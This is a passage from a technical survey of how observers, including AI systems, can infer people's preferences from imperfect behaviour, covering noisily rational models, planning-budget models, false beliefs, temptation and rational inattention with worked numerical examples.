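Here J(π) is the expected total discounted reward of policy π. Better policies are more likely, but someone who has drawn a flawed policy will show the same flaw repeatedly. Each action is evidence about which policy the person has, so it helps the observer predict the next action.

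There are far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that turns a state and a string of 1,000 random numbers into action probabilities. Each string stands for one imaginary person. They trained the network to produce people who earn high rewards and differ from one another. Then they simulated 50,000 of these people and trained a second network to predict each person's next action from everything that person had done so far.

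The predictions were tested on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soup, in three kitchen layouts. The noisily rational model predicted the players' actions no better than chance. The policy distribution had not been trained on human play beforehand, but within a single game of about three minutes it could predict nearly as well as a model trained on recordings of other players.

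Laidlaw and Dragan gave the models the goal of the game, so their experiment doesn't test preference inference, which they leave to future work. To see roughly what would change, suppose the agent in the two-exit example settles on one exit for good, with the probabilities that Carol gave to a single choice. (The full model also allows less regular habits.) Five blue choices then have probability 0.047 under hypothesis 1 and 0.731 under hypothesis 2, the same as for one blue choice, so the odds for hypothesis 2 stay at about 15 to 1 however often the agent repeats itself. These odds are far more cautious than Carol's but still well above Dan's 1.21 to 1, because an observer using this model expects people to form better habits more often than worse ones, even when the better exit is too far away to see.

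### Mistakes that come from difficulty

A chess player who overlooks a forced win ten moves deep loses about as much as one who overlooks checkmate on the next move. The noisily rational formula gives the two mistakes about the same probability because it depends only on the value at stake. An observer using this formula who keeps seeing players miss deep wins would have to conclude that they choose very noisily or don't much want to win.

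The problem is Q, the true value of each option. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that an agent would have to estimate these values perfectly to follow the formula exactly. The model therefore describes someone who works out the value of every option and then slips when choosing, but people with limited time or skill often never work these values out.

One remedy, used in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024), is to replace the constant β with a function of the state, so that an observer can expect more mistakes in a tangled maze than in an open one. But the scale problem then returns in every state. If an agent splits its choices almost evenly at one junction, the options there may be nearly equal in value, or β may be low there. The observer can distinguish these explanations only by using what the same reward function implies in other states.

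Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each choice. They work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. A second language model estimates the probability D that a person's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(k(D − t)))

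where t is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. Suppose three people out of four prefer a biased answer. With β fixed at 1, the best fit makes the biased answer worth about 1.1 more than the sound one. If the biased choices get β = 0.1 and the sound choice gets 0.9, the sound answer comes out ahead despite being outvoted.

Horter and colleagues tested this on two sets of questions designed to provoke biases, one of 205 and one of 30,000. They simulated human judges who preferred the biased answer three times out of four, and report that models trained with their method chose biased answers less often. They also needed 20 labelled examples for each bias, so that they could reverse the detector's output where it was the wrong way round. The result is encouraging for questions with a known right answer, such as puzzles about probability. But a choice between a quiet life and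 an exciting one has no known right answer, so the detector's output would depend on somebody's view of what a sensible person wants.

Lowering β also just makes each choice weaker evidence of the agent's values. It doesn't help the observer predict which mistake the agent will make next, as a model of what causes the mistakes might. *More Than Irrational* (2025) attributes apparently irrational behaviour to imperfect memory instead of noise, and *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) allows for biased beliefs and imperfect knowledge of the environment as well as noisy choice.

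## Can an observer infer how far ahead the agent plans?

Dan, who suspected that the agent could not see the orange exit, drew much safer conclusions than Carol. But he considered only two kinds of agent, and he picked the odds between them himself. Real planners differ by degrees in how far ahead they look. For example, one chess player looks two moves ahead and another eight, and either may look further in a slow game than in a fast one. Several groups of researchers have therefore treated the planning budget, the amount of search an agent does before it acts, as a second unknown, which the observer estimates together with the goal.

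### A budget for every move

Jacob and colleagues call their version a latent inference budget model, "latent" because the observer never sees the budget. Before each move, the agent draws a budget b from a distribution p(b | η), where η describes how much this agent tends to plan. It runs a search for b steps, stops, and acts on what it has found so far. The observer sees only the action. To work out how probable that action is under a candidate reward function R, she averages over the budgets the agent might have had:

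P(a | s, R, η) = Σ p(b | η) × P(a | s, R, b)

where the sum runs over the possible budgets b. She then looks for the R and η that together best explain all the recorded moves.

Suppose an agent stands at a junction. The blue exit is close by on the left, and the orange exit is eight steps away on the right. The agent looks two steps ahead half the time, five steps 30 per cent of the time and ten steps 20 per cent of the time. With the two smaller budgets it can't see orange, and it turns right only by accident, 10 per cent of the time. With the largest budget it turns right 90 per cent of the time if it prefers orange and 10 per cent of the time if it prefers blue. The probability of a right turn is then:

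- Prefers orange: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26
- Prefers blue: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.10

One right turn favours orange by 2.6 to 1. A left turn favours blue by only 1.2 to 1, because its probability is 0.90 if the agent prefers blue and 0.74 if it prefers orange. A move that takes foresight is better evidence of the agent's values than one a short-sighted agent would have made anyway. The right turn is also evidence about the agent's budget. If the agent prefers orange, the probability that it was looking ten steps ahead on that move rises from 20 per cent to 0.18 / 0.26, or 69 per cent.

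The model draws a new budget for every move, but η, which sets how likely each budget is, stays the same. This avoids the error Dan had to avoid, of supposing that the agent's short-sightedness is decided anew each day. If the agent in the two-exit example takes blue every time, the observer can choose an η that puts all the weight on short budgets, which leaves her as undecided about orange as Dan was.

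Computing the sum could take a lot of computation. Running a separate search for each budget from 1 to 20 would take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps. Jacob and colleagues avoid most of this work by assuming that the agent uses an anytime algorithm, which can stop at any moment and still give an answer. Each step builds on the one before, so a 20-step search produces the answers for all the smaller budgets along the way, and the observer needs only those 20 steps. Many common search methods work like this. The assumption would be less suitable for someone solving an equation, who may have no usable answer until the last line.

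### Mazes, colours and chess

Jacob and colleagues first tried the model on simulated agents in a maze with five exits, each worth a different amount. The five agents had budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. Each agent roughly estimated how promising a square was from its distance to the exits. It looked for the best square it could reach within its budget and chose its next step accordingly, with some noise.

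The budget model correctly predicted 44 per cent of the agents' moves in held-out situations, compared with 20 per cent for the noisily rational model and 16 per cent for a model that gave every agent a budget of 20. The budget model also inferred the five agents' budgets almost perfectly, whereas the noisily rational model's β was similar for all five.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because Jacob and colleagues simulated the agents from the budget model itself. The test shows that the method can recover a budget when its assumptions are exactly right, but it doesn't show how people plan. The noise model was also a weak baseline, since a blind guess among four directions would be right 25 per cent of the time. They suspect that the remaining errors came entirely from mistakes about what the exits were worth, though some must have come from the agents' noise, which nobody could predict.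 If they are mostly right, the observer learned how far ahead each agent looked without learning very accurately what it wanted.

The other two tests used records of real people. In the first, a speaker sees three colours and has to describe one so that a listener can pick it out. A shade that most people would call purple may be better described as "blue" if another of the three is more obviously purple. To see this, the speaker has to imagine how a listener would interpret each word, and a more sophisticated listener can imagine the speaker doing so. The budget is the number of levels of this reasoning. Jacob and colleagues used almost 47,000 rounds of the game and sorted the pairs of players into six groups by how often they won.

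The budget model identified the colour the speaker meant 84.0 per cent of the time, against 83.9 per cent for the noise model. When the rounds were grouped by difficulty, it did slightly worse than the noise model, at 82.7 against 83.5 per cent. A listener who took every word literally was right 83.3 per cent of the time, which left little room for any model of reasoning to do better. Judging by the inferred budgets, the weakest players looked like purely literal speakers, while the stronger ones looked like a mixture of literal speakers and speakers who considered the listener. When the rounds were grouped by difficulty, only the hardest showed signs that speakers considered the listener.

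For chess, the budget was the number of positions a player explored before moving. The players' goal was known, so this tested only the inference of budgets. The budget model predicted 44.2 per cent of moves, compared with 42.1 per cent for a program that imitated human players without any search. It was less than half a percentage point better than a model that gave every player the same amount of search but varied how readily they explored unfamiliar moves. But the inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating, and the time allowed per move.

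The effect of time is the most convincing of these, because the clock limits how much players can think regardless of talent. The link with rating is harder to interpret. Jacob and colleagues used the same estimate of each position's value for every player. If strong players are better at judging a position at a glance, the model would overestimate how much they search, and the higher budgets inferred for them may partly reflect better judgement. Players can also learn to plan further ahead with practice, so a budget inferred from old games may not fit new ones.

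### Plans that run out

The agents in these models plan again before every move, but people often make a plan, follow it for a while and make a new one when it runs out. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes an observer that assumes agents plan this way.

Their agent has a goal, such as collecting a particular gem from a maze with locked doors. It begins by drawing a budget, here the number of situations it will examine. After each one it may feel like giving up, and the second time that happens it stops. With the settings in their main tests, it carries on with probability 0.95 each time, which gives an average budget of 38 situations. The search is guided by a score,

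f = cost of getting here + estimated cost from here to the goal

and the agent usually examines the situation with the lowest score next, though not always. When its budget is spent, it follows the partial plan that leads to the last situation it examined. It plans again only if it reaches the end of that plan or finds itself somewhere the plan did not foresee.

An agent like this can fail in a way that noise does not explain well, because every step makes sense given how far ahead the agent looked. Its estimate of the remaining distance ignores the doors, so it may use its only key on a door that takes it nearer the gem and then find a second door behind the first.

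To infer the goal, the observer would ideally consider every plan the agent could have made for every goal, but there are far too many, so she uses a particle filter. The filter keeps a limited number of hypotheses, called particles, each with one goal and a partial plan for reaching it. When the agent moves, the observer raises the weight of the particles that predicted the move and lowers the weight of the others. If too few particles hold most of the weight, she drops low-weight particles and copies high-weight ones. She extends a particle's plan only when the agent reaches its end, so she never has to solve the whole maze. In the accuracy tests, ten particles per goal were enough.

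Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fix the distribution of planning budgets in advance, and their observer infers only which plans the agent probably made. By contrast, an observer using Jacob and colleagues' model would estimate the agent's general persistence.

They compared their method with Bayesian IRL with a noisily rational planner on four tasks: driving a taxi round a small grid, the gem maze, stacking lettered blocks to spell a word, and attacking a network of computer servers. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first when the agent was halfway through.

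| Task | Possible goals | Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL with the path known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 56% | 42% | 44% |
| Gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 60% |
| Blocks | 5 | 84% | 49% | 80% |
| Servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

Bayesian IRL did no better than guessing on the gems and the servers, mainly because it has to work out the value of every situation for every goal and ran out of time. On the gem task it took an average of 154 seconds per step, compared with 0.86 seconds for the particle filter. The last column shows a version that knew in advance which situations the agent would pass through and could concentrate on those. It couldn't be used to follow an agent live, but it avoids most of the computing problem and did much better. Three quarters of the way through, it was ahead on all four tasks. So these results mostly show that an observer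 who assumes limited planning has much less computing to do. They are weaker evidence that she understands mistakes better, especially as the imperfect agents in this test also came from the model itself.

In a separate check, five people did the gem and block tasks. Three-quarters of the way through, the method ranked their true goals first 79 per cent of the time on the gem task and 73 per cent on the block task, so it doesn't seem to depend on the agent planning exactly as modelled.

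### What human observers make of a failed plan

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to watch ten of the gem-hunters' journeys, six of them inefficient or failed, and to say every few steps which gem the agent was after. The particle filter's answers correlated with theirs at 0.89, and those of Bayesian IRL at 0.51, even though Bayesian IRL was given the path in advance. On one journey the agent picked up a key and later turned back for a second, which it needed only for the blue gem. The human observers switched their answer to blue. Bayesian IRL kept assigning a high probability to the yellow gem, because it assumes a noisily rational agent, which quite often undoes its last few steps, so turning back was only weak evidence about its goal.

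The pilot was small, with only eight observers. The follow-up study, *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* by Arwa Alanqary and colleagues, used 18 people for the gems and 27 for the blocks. Besides making slips, the agent in this model plans only a limited way ahead and sometimes confuses its goal with a similar one, as when someone spells "pear" as "paer". The model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.87 for the gems and 0.86 for the blocks.

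One agent in the gem maze wanted the red gem, which lay behind two locked doors. It used its key on the first door without collecting the other two keys and got stuck at the second. The human observers recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, although they could see it would never get there. The bounded model made the same inference. The noisily rational model instead lowered its probability for red at that moment and raised it for yellow, the only gem the agent could still reach without a key. This model assumes that the agent knows the value of every situation and acts on that knowledge with some noise, so it treats throwing away the chance of the red gem as a sign of not wanting it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that machines should not treat people's failures as evidence that they never wanted to succeed.

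The noise model had similar trouble with the misspelt word. After the agent built "paer", the noise model gave more weight to "reap", because fewer moves would turn the tower into that word. People and the full model both inferred "pear".

The noise model did slightly better than the full model when the gem-hunter only took a few false steps, as expected, since it describes that kind of mistake. It also did well on planning errors in the block task that took only one or two moves to correct. An observer gains most from modelling the planning budget when mistakes go on for a long time or can't be undone.

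Alanqary and colleagues measured how closely each model agreed with human observers, though, and people may misread each other. They also chose each model's settings to maximize this agreement. The results are good evidence about how people explain failure, but they only indirectly support the idea that those explanations are true.

In all these studies the observer had a short list of possible goals and knew that one of them was right. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) works without such a list. A robot watches a person do a task between one and three times, and an AI model that handles images and text proposes goals as short computer programs, such as one for putting the utensils in the pot in order of size. A planner then scores how rational the demonstration would have been under each proposal, and the AI model uses the scores to suggest better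 ones. Compared with systems that lacked this scoring, the method raised the robot's success rate on new arrangements of objects by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and 28 after three. It shows that an observer can infer goals without a preset list, but the robot doesn't learn how far ahead the person was thinking, because the scores come from a noisily rational model of only the choice of plan and the movements that carry it out.

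### Foresight that changes with the situation

A pedestrian may think several lanes ahead while standing on the pavement and only about the next car once she is in the road. Kim and colleagues let the depth of planning vary from moment to moment. For each participant they learned a single reward function, and they trained several policies on it that differed in how many steps of reward they added up before relying on an estimate of the rest. For the street-crossing game the depths were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps, and for a highway-driving game they were 12 to 24 steps, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. A further program, the router, then learned how much weight to give each depth h in each state:

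π(a | s) = Σ p(h | s) πₕ(a | s)

This is the same kind of average over budgets as before, except that the probabilities now depend on the state.

The data came from 52 people who crossed the street about 5,800 times and 47 people who made about 4,100 drives. On the highway, the standard method predicted 63 per cent of actions in scenarios held back for testing, and the new one predicted 72 per cent. Intermediate versions show where the improvement came from:

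| Version | Street crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, full foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mixture of depths, fixed for each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixture of depths, varying with the state | 64.7% | 71.8% |

Most of the gain in the street-crossing game comes from simply limiting foresight, but on the highway, letting foresight vary with the state matters more.

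A program that copied people's actions directly, without inferring any reward, predicted 69 per cent of actions in the street and 79 per cent on the highway. The highway drivers did nothing in about 79 per cent of the test moments, so a program that always predicted "do nothing" would also have beaten the new method on the highway. But that program would be useless for finding out what the drivers wanted.

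The inferred rewards hardly depended on the model of foresight. The correlation between the rewards from the new method and those from the standard one was about 0.75 for street crossing and 0.86 for driving, which is about how well two runs of the same method agreed. So the better model of planning improved predictions of what people would do but changed little about the conclusions on what they valued. Kim and colleagues do not claim to have found the participants' true reward functions.

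In the street-crossing game, both methods partly separated values from behaviour. Kim and colleagues sorted the situations into ten types, by position on the road and closeness of the nearest car. The inferred reward was higher for moving forward than for standing still in all ten, although people stood still more often in six of them. This fits the reading that they wanted to cross and were waiting for a gap.

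It is less clear that the inferred depth measures how far ahead anyone was looking. The policies don't search when they act. "Depth" describes how Kim and colleagues trained them, and if the estimates of later reward were perfect, training at any depth would have the same effect on average. They checked the inferred depths against questionnaires. More anxious people showed less variation in depth (a correlation of −0.30), but this was not significant after adjusting for people's scores. More impulsive drivers changed their depth more when they came near another car (0.42, after the same adjustment), but that measure of change was only weakly reproducible across training runs. Kim and colleagues suggest putting the same people under time pressure to see whether the inferred depth falls. That would be a much better test, similar to the one the chess clock already provided.

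### Predicting the budget from the cost of thinking

All of these observers estimate the budget from behaviour or assume a distribution for it. An observer could instead predict it using resource rationality, which Lieder (2020) uses to mean thinking in whatever way gets the most out of limited time and brainpower. The idea comes from computer science, where Russell and Subramanian defined bounded optimality in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). A program is bounded-optimal for a particular machine if no other program the machine could run would make it perform better. This standard is always attainable because it excludes programs the machine couldn't run.

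Applied to planning, the idea is that an agent should look further ahead only while the expected benefit exceeds the cost of the extra thought. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes this as putting the cost of cognitive resources into the agent's utility function. If each step of search costs c, the agent chooses the budget b that maximises

expected value of the action it will choose after b steps − c × b

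Suppose a blue exit worth 4 is two steps away. Half of all mazes also have an orange exit worth 10, eight steps away, and the other half have no other exit. If each step of lookahead subtracts c from the agent's payoff, looking two steps ahead gives 4 − 2c. Looking eight steps ahead gives an average of ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 − 8c, or 7 − 8c, which is higher only if c is below 0.5. An agent with c = 1 should therefore take the blue exit without looking for another.

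If the value of the orange exit rises to 20, the longer search gives 12 − 8c, and the same agent should look for that exit. If its budget were fixed, its behaviour would not change. Under resource rationality, the budget grows with the stakes, which an observer can check. An observer who knows what the exits are worth to the agent can also infer from its change of behaviour that c lies between 0.5 and 1.33.

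But if the observer doesn't know what the exits are worth to the agent, she again can't determine the scale of its values. An agent that values every exit half as much, and minds the effort of thinking half as much, behaves in exactly the same way. So an agent that gives up the search early may find thinking hard or may not care much about the result.

The theory is attractive because it narrows the possible explanations. As Lieder and Griffiths (2020) note in *Resource-rational analysis*, infinitely many mental processes could produce any given behaviour, and assuming that people make good use of their limited resources rules out most of them. This assumption also explains some habits that look irrational at first, such as taking the first option that is good enough, which Herbert Simon recommended in the 1950s for agents that can't examine everything. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024),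 in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, favour the same approach for inferring human values. They point out that any list of known biases may leave out important ones, and that a program that tries to learn people's biases without constraints on what they might be may learn the wrong ones.

The main objection is that people may not use their resources well, and an observer who assumes that they do will mistake their errors for preferences. Suppose that, for the employees who never joined their company's retirement plan, the matching contributions are worth 1,000 dollars a year and the form takes an hour. If an employee is making the best use of her time and attention, either she values that hour at more than 1,000 dollars or she doesn't much want the money. The observer can't conclude that she is just putting it off. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that a bias towards rational explanations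 sometimes misleads researchers, but they are referring to older theories that ignored the mind's limits, and they see realistic limits as the remedy. But an observer who can also freely choose how large a penalty to put on thinking can make almost any behaviour look optimal.

A way of thinking can be the best one overall and still fail in a particular case. An agent that is used to mazes with nothing beyond the first exit does well to stop there, but this habit will make it miss a better exit further on in a different maze. The observer therefore has to know which situations shaped the agent's habits as well as which situation it is in now.

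The observer could separately measure how burdensome a person finds thinking, using tasks where she already knows what the rewards are worth to that person. This would leave her less freedom to make up a figure for that burden, but she would have to assume that people ration their thinking about their own lives as they do in her tests.

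## How are false beliefs, overlooked options and impatience told apart from preferences?

An agent that plans far ahead can still have the facts wrong, give in to temptation or overlook an option. Each of these tends to produce a pattern of behaviour, over several choices or one long enough route, that a simple preference would not.

### A walk past the Korean truck

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes a student looking for lunch on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. From his office he can see a Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot, which may hold a Lebanese truck, a Mexican truck or nothing. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched this walk judged that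 he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find it, although the Mexican truck was not there.

A smaller version of the example shows how an observer could reach that conclusion. Suppose the observer knows that Korean food is the student's second choice, but not whether his favourite is Lebanese or Mexican, or which of those two trucks he expects to find in the far spot. The observer starts by treating the four combinations of favourite and expectation as equally plausible. At each of his two decisions, the student has a 90 per cent chance of doing what makes sense given his tastes and beliefs.

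| Favourite | Truck he expects | Chance he walks past | Chance he then turns back | Probability after he walks past | Probability after he turns back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanese | Lebanese | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45% | 9% |
| Lebanese | Mexican | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5% | 1% |
| Mexican | Lebanese | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5% | 9% |
| Mexican | Mexican | 0.9 | 0.9 | 45% | 81% |

When he walks past the Korean truck, the observer becomes 90 per cent sure that his favourite food matches the truck he expects to find. He could like Lebanese food and expect the Lebanese truck, or like Mexican food and expect the Mexican truck, and both pairs explain the walk equally well. She therefore still thinks each food is equally likely to be his favourite, and each truck equally likely to be the one he expects. She can separate his preference from his belief only when he sees the Lebanese truck and turns back, which makes her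 90 per cent sure that he prefers Mexican food.

An observer who assumed that he knew which truck was there would do much worse. She would use only the two rows in which he expects the Lebanese truck. The first half of the walk would favour Lebanese food by 9 to 1 and the second half would favour Mexican food by 9 to 1, so she would end with the same odds she started with.

Baker and colleagues write the inference for a single action as

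P(B₀, B₁, D, V, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | V, B₀) × P(V | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

Here S is the situation, V is what the agent can see from where it stands, B₀ and B₁ are its beliefs before and after looking, D is its desires and A is its action. Taking the terms from right to left, the observer starts with a prior, works out what the agent can see, updates the agent's beliefs by Bayes' rule, and calculates how likely a noisily rational agent with those beliefs and desires would be to take the action. Each step the agent takes also slightly lowers its utility.

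They compared this model with the ratings that 16 people gave to 73 animated walks, after excluding five that made no sense for a rational agent. The model's answers correlated with people's at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. When the model assumed that the student always knew where the trucks were, the correlation for beliefs was about zero, as one would expect, but the correlation for desires also fell, to 0.72. When walking carried no penalty in the model, the correlations were 0.75 for desires and 0.10 for beliefs, probably because a detour then needs no explanation. The student in the animations had no real desires to check the answers against, so these figures measure only agreement with human observers.

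*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) starts from a similar formula and assumes the agent knows its surroundings perfectly. The observer then has to infer only the goal and the starting situation, which takes less computation, but she can't attribute the student's detour to a false belief.

In a second experiment, Baker and colleagues told people what the agent liked but not which food cart stood where. People had to infer this from the agent's route, and their answers correlated with the model's at 0.91. So an observer who already knows an agent's preferences can use its actions as evidence of what it saw and believed.

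### Being wrong about how things work

The student was wrong about where a truck was. People can also be wrong about what their actions will do. A beginner in a sailing boat wants to reach the left bank, so she pushes the tiller left, and the boat turns right. An observer who assumes she understands tillers will conclude that she wants to reach the right bank.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, deal with such errors by first watching people do tasks whose rewards the observer knows. They use the equations

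Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

where the first sum runs over next states and the second over actions, and the person picks actions in proportion to exp Q. T gives the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Ordinary IRL sets T to the true probabilities and infers R. Reddy and colleagues set R to the known rewards and look for T, the person's own idea of what her actions do. On a new task, they keep that T and infer R.

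One known task is not enough to identify what the sailor believes her actions do. If the instructor only ever asks her to reach the left bank, an observer can explain almost anything she does by supposing that she thinks every push leads there. If the instructor also asks her to reach the right bank, the observer must find a single set of beliefs that fits both attempts. Reddy and colleagues also try a second remedy, assuming that any effect the person expects from an action is the real effect of one of the available actions. This suits someone who has mixed up the controls.

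In a simulated grid, standard IRL failed to learn the rewards of agents with false beliefs about their actions, but succeeded once Reddy and colleagues gave it the beliefs they had inferred. A rival method that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than theirs. They say their method could in principle work without known rewards, but that the beliefs would then usually be too difficult to learn.

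In another experiment, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Players often crashed, as though they underestimated gravity, and the beliefs inferred from their play matched a slower game than the real one. A program then used these beliefs to work out where each player expected the craft to go next, and steered it there. Players landed successfully more often, and their average agreement that the game did what they intended rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

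I am less sure that the players had false beliefs. They made only 18 actions a minute without help, compared with 84 with it, so some may have known how fast the craft was falling and been unable to keep up. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people might understand the real rules but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. The inferred "beliefs" would still help an observer work out what a player was trying to do, but she shouldn't expect explaining the rules to correct the mistakes.

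### Giving in on the way

Impatience is hard to tell from preference if the observer sees only one choice. Someone who takes 100 dollars today over 110 tomorrow may care much less about later rewards. If she also prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30, but changes her mind on day 30, the reversal suggests impatience.

A constant discount factor cannot produce this reversal, because a day's delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion whenever it comes. Hyperbolic discounting can. It multiplies a reward that is d steps away by

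1 / (1 + kd)

where k sets how steeply the agent discounts. With k = 1, the 110 dollars are worth 110/2 = 55 today if they come tomorrow, which is less than 100. A month ahead, the comparison is 110/32 = 3.44 against 100/31 = 3.23, and the larger sum wins.

Such an agent may or may not foresee its own change of mind. A naive agent plans as if its future self will weigh the options as it does now. A sophisticated agent knows that it will weigh them differently once the delay has shrunk to zero. Alice, who set out for the vegetarian café and stopped for a donut, is naive. Evans and colleagues compare her with Beth, a sophisticated agent with similar preferences who takes a longer route to avoid the donut shop.

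A made-up example shows why they act differently. Suppose k = 1, a donut is worth 10 and a meal at the café is worth 18. Donut shop D1 is 8 steps from the start. The short route to the café takes 11 steps and passes donut shop D2 after 9. A longer route takes 13 steps and stays far from both donut shops.

| Option | Seen from the start | Seen one step from D2 |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | 10/9 = 1.11 | |
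| D2 | 10/10 = 1.00 | 10/2 = 5.00 |
| Café by the short route | 18/12 = 1.50 | 18/4 = 4.50 |
| Café by the long route | 18/14 = 1.29 | |

Alice sets off on the short route because the café looks best from the start. One step from D2, the donut looks better and she goes in. Beth works out that the short route would end in a donut at D2, worth 1.00 to her now, so she takes the long route. If the long route were closed, she would go straight to D1, since she expects to end up with a donut anyway and D1 is closer.

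If Alice is naive and makes no random errors, her route also implies that the café is worth between 13.3 and 20 to her. If it were worth less, she would have gone to D1 at the start, and if it were worth more, she would have walked past D2.

Both routes have other explanations. Alice may not have known that D1 was open, or she may prefer D2. Beth's route also leads past a noodle shop. If the shop was closed and Beth didn't know, she may have gone there first and settled for the café. If she knew it was closed, her route is no evidence of how much she likes noodles. Evans and colleagues' program therefore jointly infers the agent's preferences, beliefs, discount rate, noise and type (naive, sophisticated or neither).

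In two experiments, people explained the same routes. The 120 participants in the first knew that the agent had accurate information and had already seen her go to the café twice. They gave their highest ratings to the explanations that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. In the second experiment, participants did not have this background and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's. False beliefs and differences in taste now ranked above temptation, both for the participants and for the program. Temptation explains Alice's route only if the café's value falls in a fairly narrow range (13.3 to 20 in the example), so it is a less likely explanation without other evidence.

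In the third experiment, 50 people saw an agent eat donuts twice and go to the café once, by Beth's long route. The program gave a 59 per cent probability that the agent preferred the café, and 54 per cent of participants thought it did. With so few participants, that result can't be distinguished from an even split. But a model without temptation infers that the agent prefers donuts and treats the café visit as a random error, so an even split would still suggest that many people didn't simply count meals.

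The routes can show that the agent's ranking changes as she gets closer to the donut, but not which ranking is the real one. Evans and colleagues use the undiscounted values, which favours the ranking she has at a distance. Someone who thinks that people find out what they want only when it is in front of them might disagree.

### Options the agent never noticed

In *Revealed Attention* (2012), the economists Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay gave a rule for inferring from someone's choices alone which options she noticed. They assume that she has a stable ranking of the options and picks the best one she notices, and that removing an option she hadn't noticed doesn't change which others she notices. So if removing y changes her choice from x to something else, she must have noticed y, and since she chose x anyway, she prefers x to y.

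Ann broke the weak axiom when she took an apple over a banana and a cherry, then took the banana over the apple once the cherry was gone. Under the new rule, the observer can conclude that Ann noticed the cherry and likes apples better than cherries. The observer still can't tell how Ann ranks apples and bananas. Ann may prefer bananas and have overlooked the banana in the first choice, or prefer apples and have overlooked the apple in the second.

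An observer can use the rule to infer a preference only when someone's choices are inconsistent. If Ann had taken the apple from every bowl that contained one, removing another fruit would never have changed her choice. She might love apples, or she might notice nothing else whenever there is an apple. An observer who allows for any amount of inattention couldn't tell these two explanations apart.

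The central assumption is reasonable for someone who looks only at the first ten search results, because deleting the fiftieth result doesn't change the first ten. It is less reasonable in a crowded shop, where removing products that a shopper never noticed individually may make it easier for her to see the rest.

### When paying attention takes effort

Ann may overlook things because looking carefully isn't worth the effort. Economists call this rational inattention when the agent weighs the benefit of finding out more against the effort and then makes the best use of what she learns. Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin developed tests for it that need a different kind of data. The observer must know the true situation on each occasion, which the agent has to find out, and must record how often the agent picks each option in each situation.

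Suppose a red box holds an apple on one day in four, and a blue box holds a banana on the other days. Ann can open one box each day, and faint marks on the lids give her some idea of which is full. Over 1,000 days, she opens the red box on 225 of the 250 apple days and on 375 of the 750 banana days. She opens the red box 600 times in all and usually finds it empty, which looks careless.

But on those 600 days she got 225 apples, and opening the blue box instead would have got her 375 bananas. If she makes good use of what she knows, 225 apples must be worth at least as much to her as 375 bananas, so an apple is worth at least 1.67 bananas. On the 400 days when she opened the blue box, she got 375 bananas and could have had 25 apples instead, so an apple is worth at most 15 bananas. *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception* (Caplin and Martin, 2015) proposed this test. It requires that,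 for each option the agent picks, replacing it with another option every time she picked it would not have made her better off on average. With this test, the observer can recover a preference without knowing what the agent saw.

The second test, which Caplin and Dean (2015) added in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, uses several sets of stakes. Suppose Ann is right 70 per cent of the time in a session that pays 1 dollar per correct choice, and 80 per cent of the time in one that pays 5 dollars. One choice from each session earns her an average total of 0.7 × 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.70 dollars. Swapping her levels of attention would have earned her 0.8 × 1 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.30 dollars for the same total effort, so she put her attention where it earned more. If she had been more accurate when the stakes were low, no assumption about how much effort attention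 takes could have explained her choices.

Her accuracy also shows roughly how much the extra attention costs her. She didn't bother when it would have brought her 10 cents a choice, but she did when it brought her 50, so the cost is between 10 and 50 cents a choice. Caplin and Dean proved that, if the observer knows the payoffs, choices pass both tests exactly when some cost of attention explains them. That cost can take almost any form, so passing is fairly weak evidence that the agent really weighs costs and benefits.

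Ann makes each choice once, but many decisions require an agent to keep gathering evidence and decide when to stop. Rawat and Rust point out that a model of rational inattention then has to track the agent's beliefs as it learns. Krishnamurthy brings both problems into IRL, asking how an observer can tell whether an agent chooses its information and actions optimally, and how to infer the agent's costs of continuing and stopping. His main example is an enemy radar that adapts its sensing as a drone moves.

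### Two doctors who stop too early

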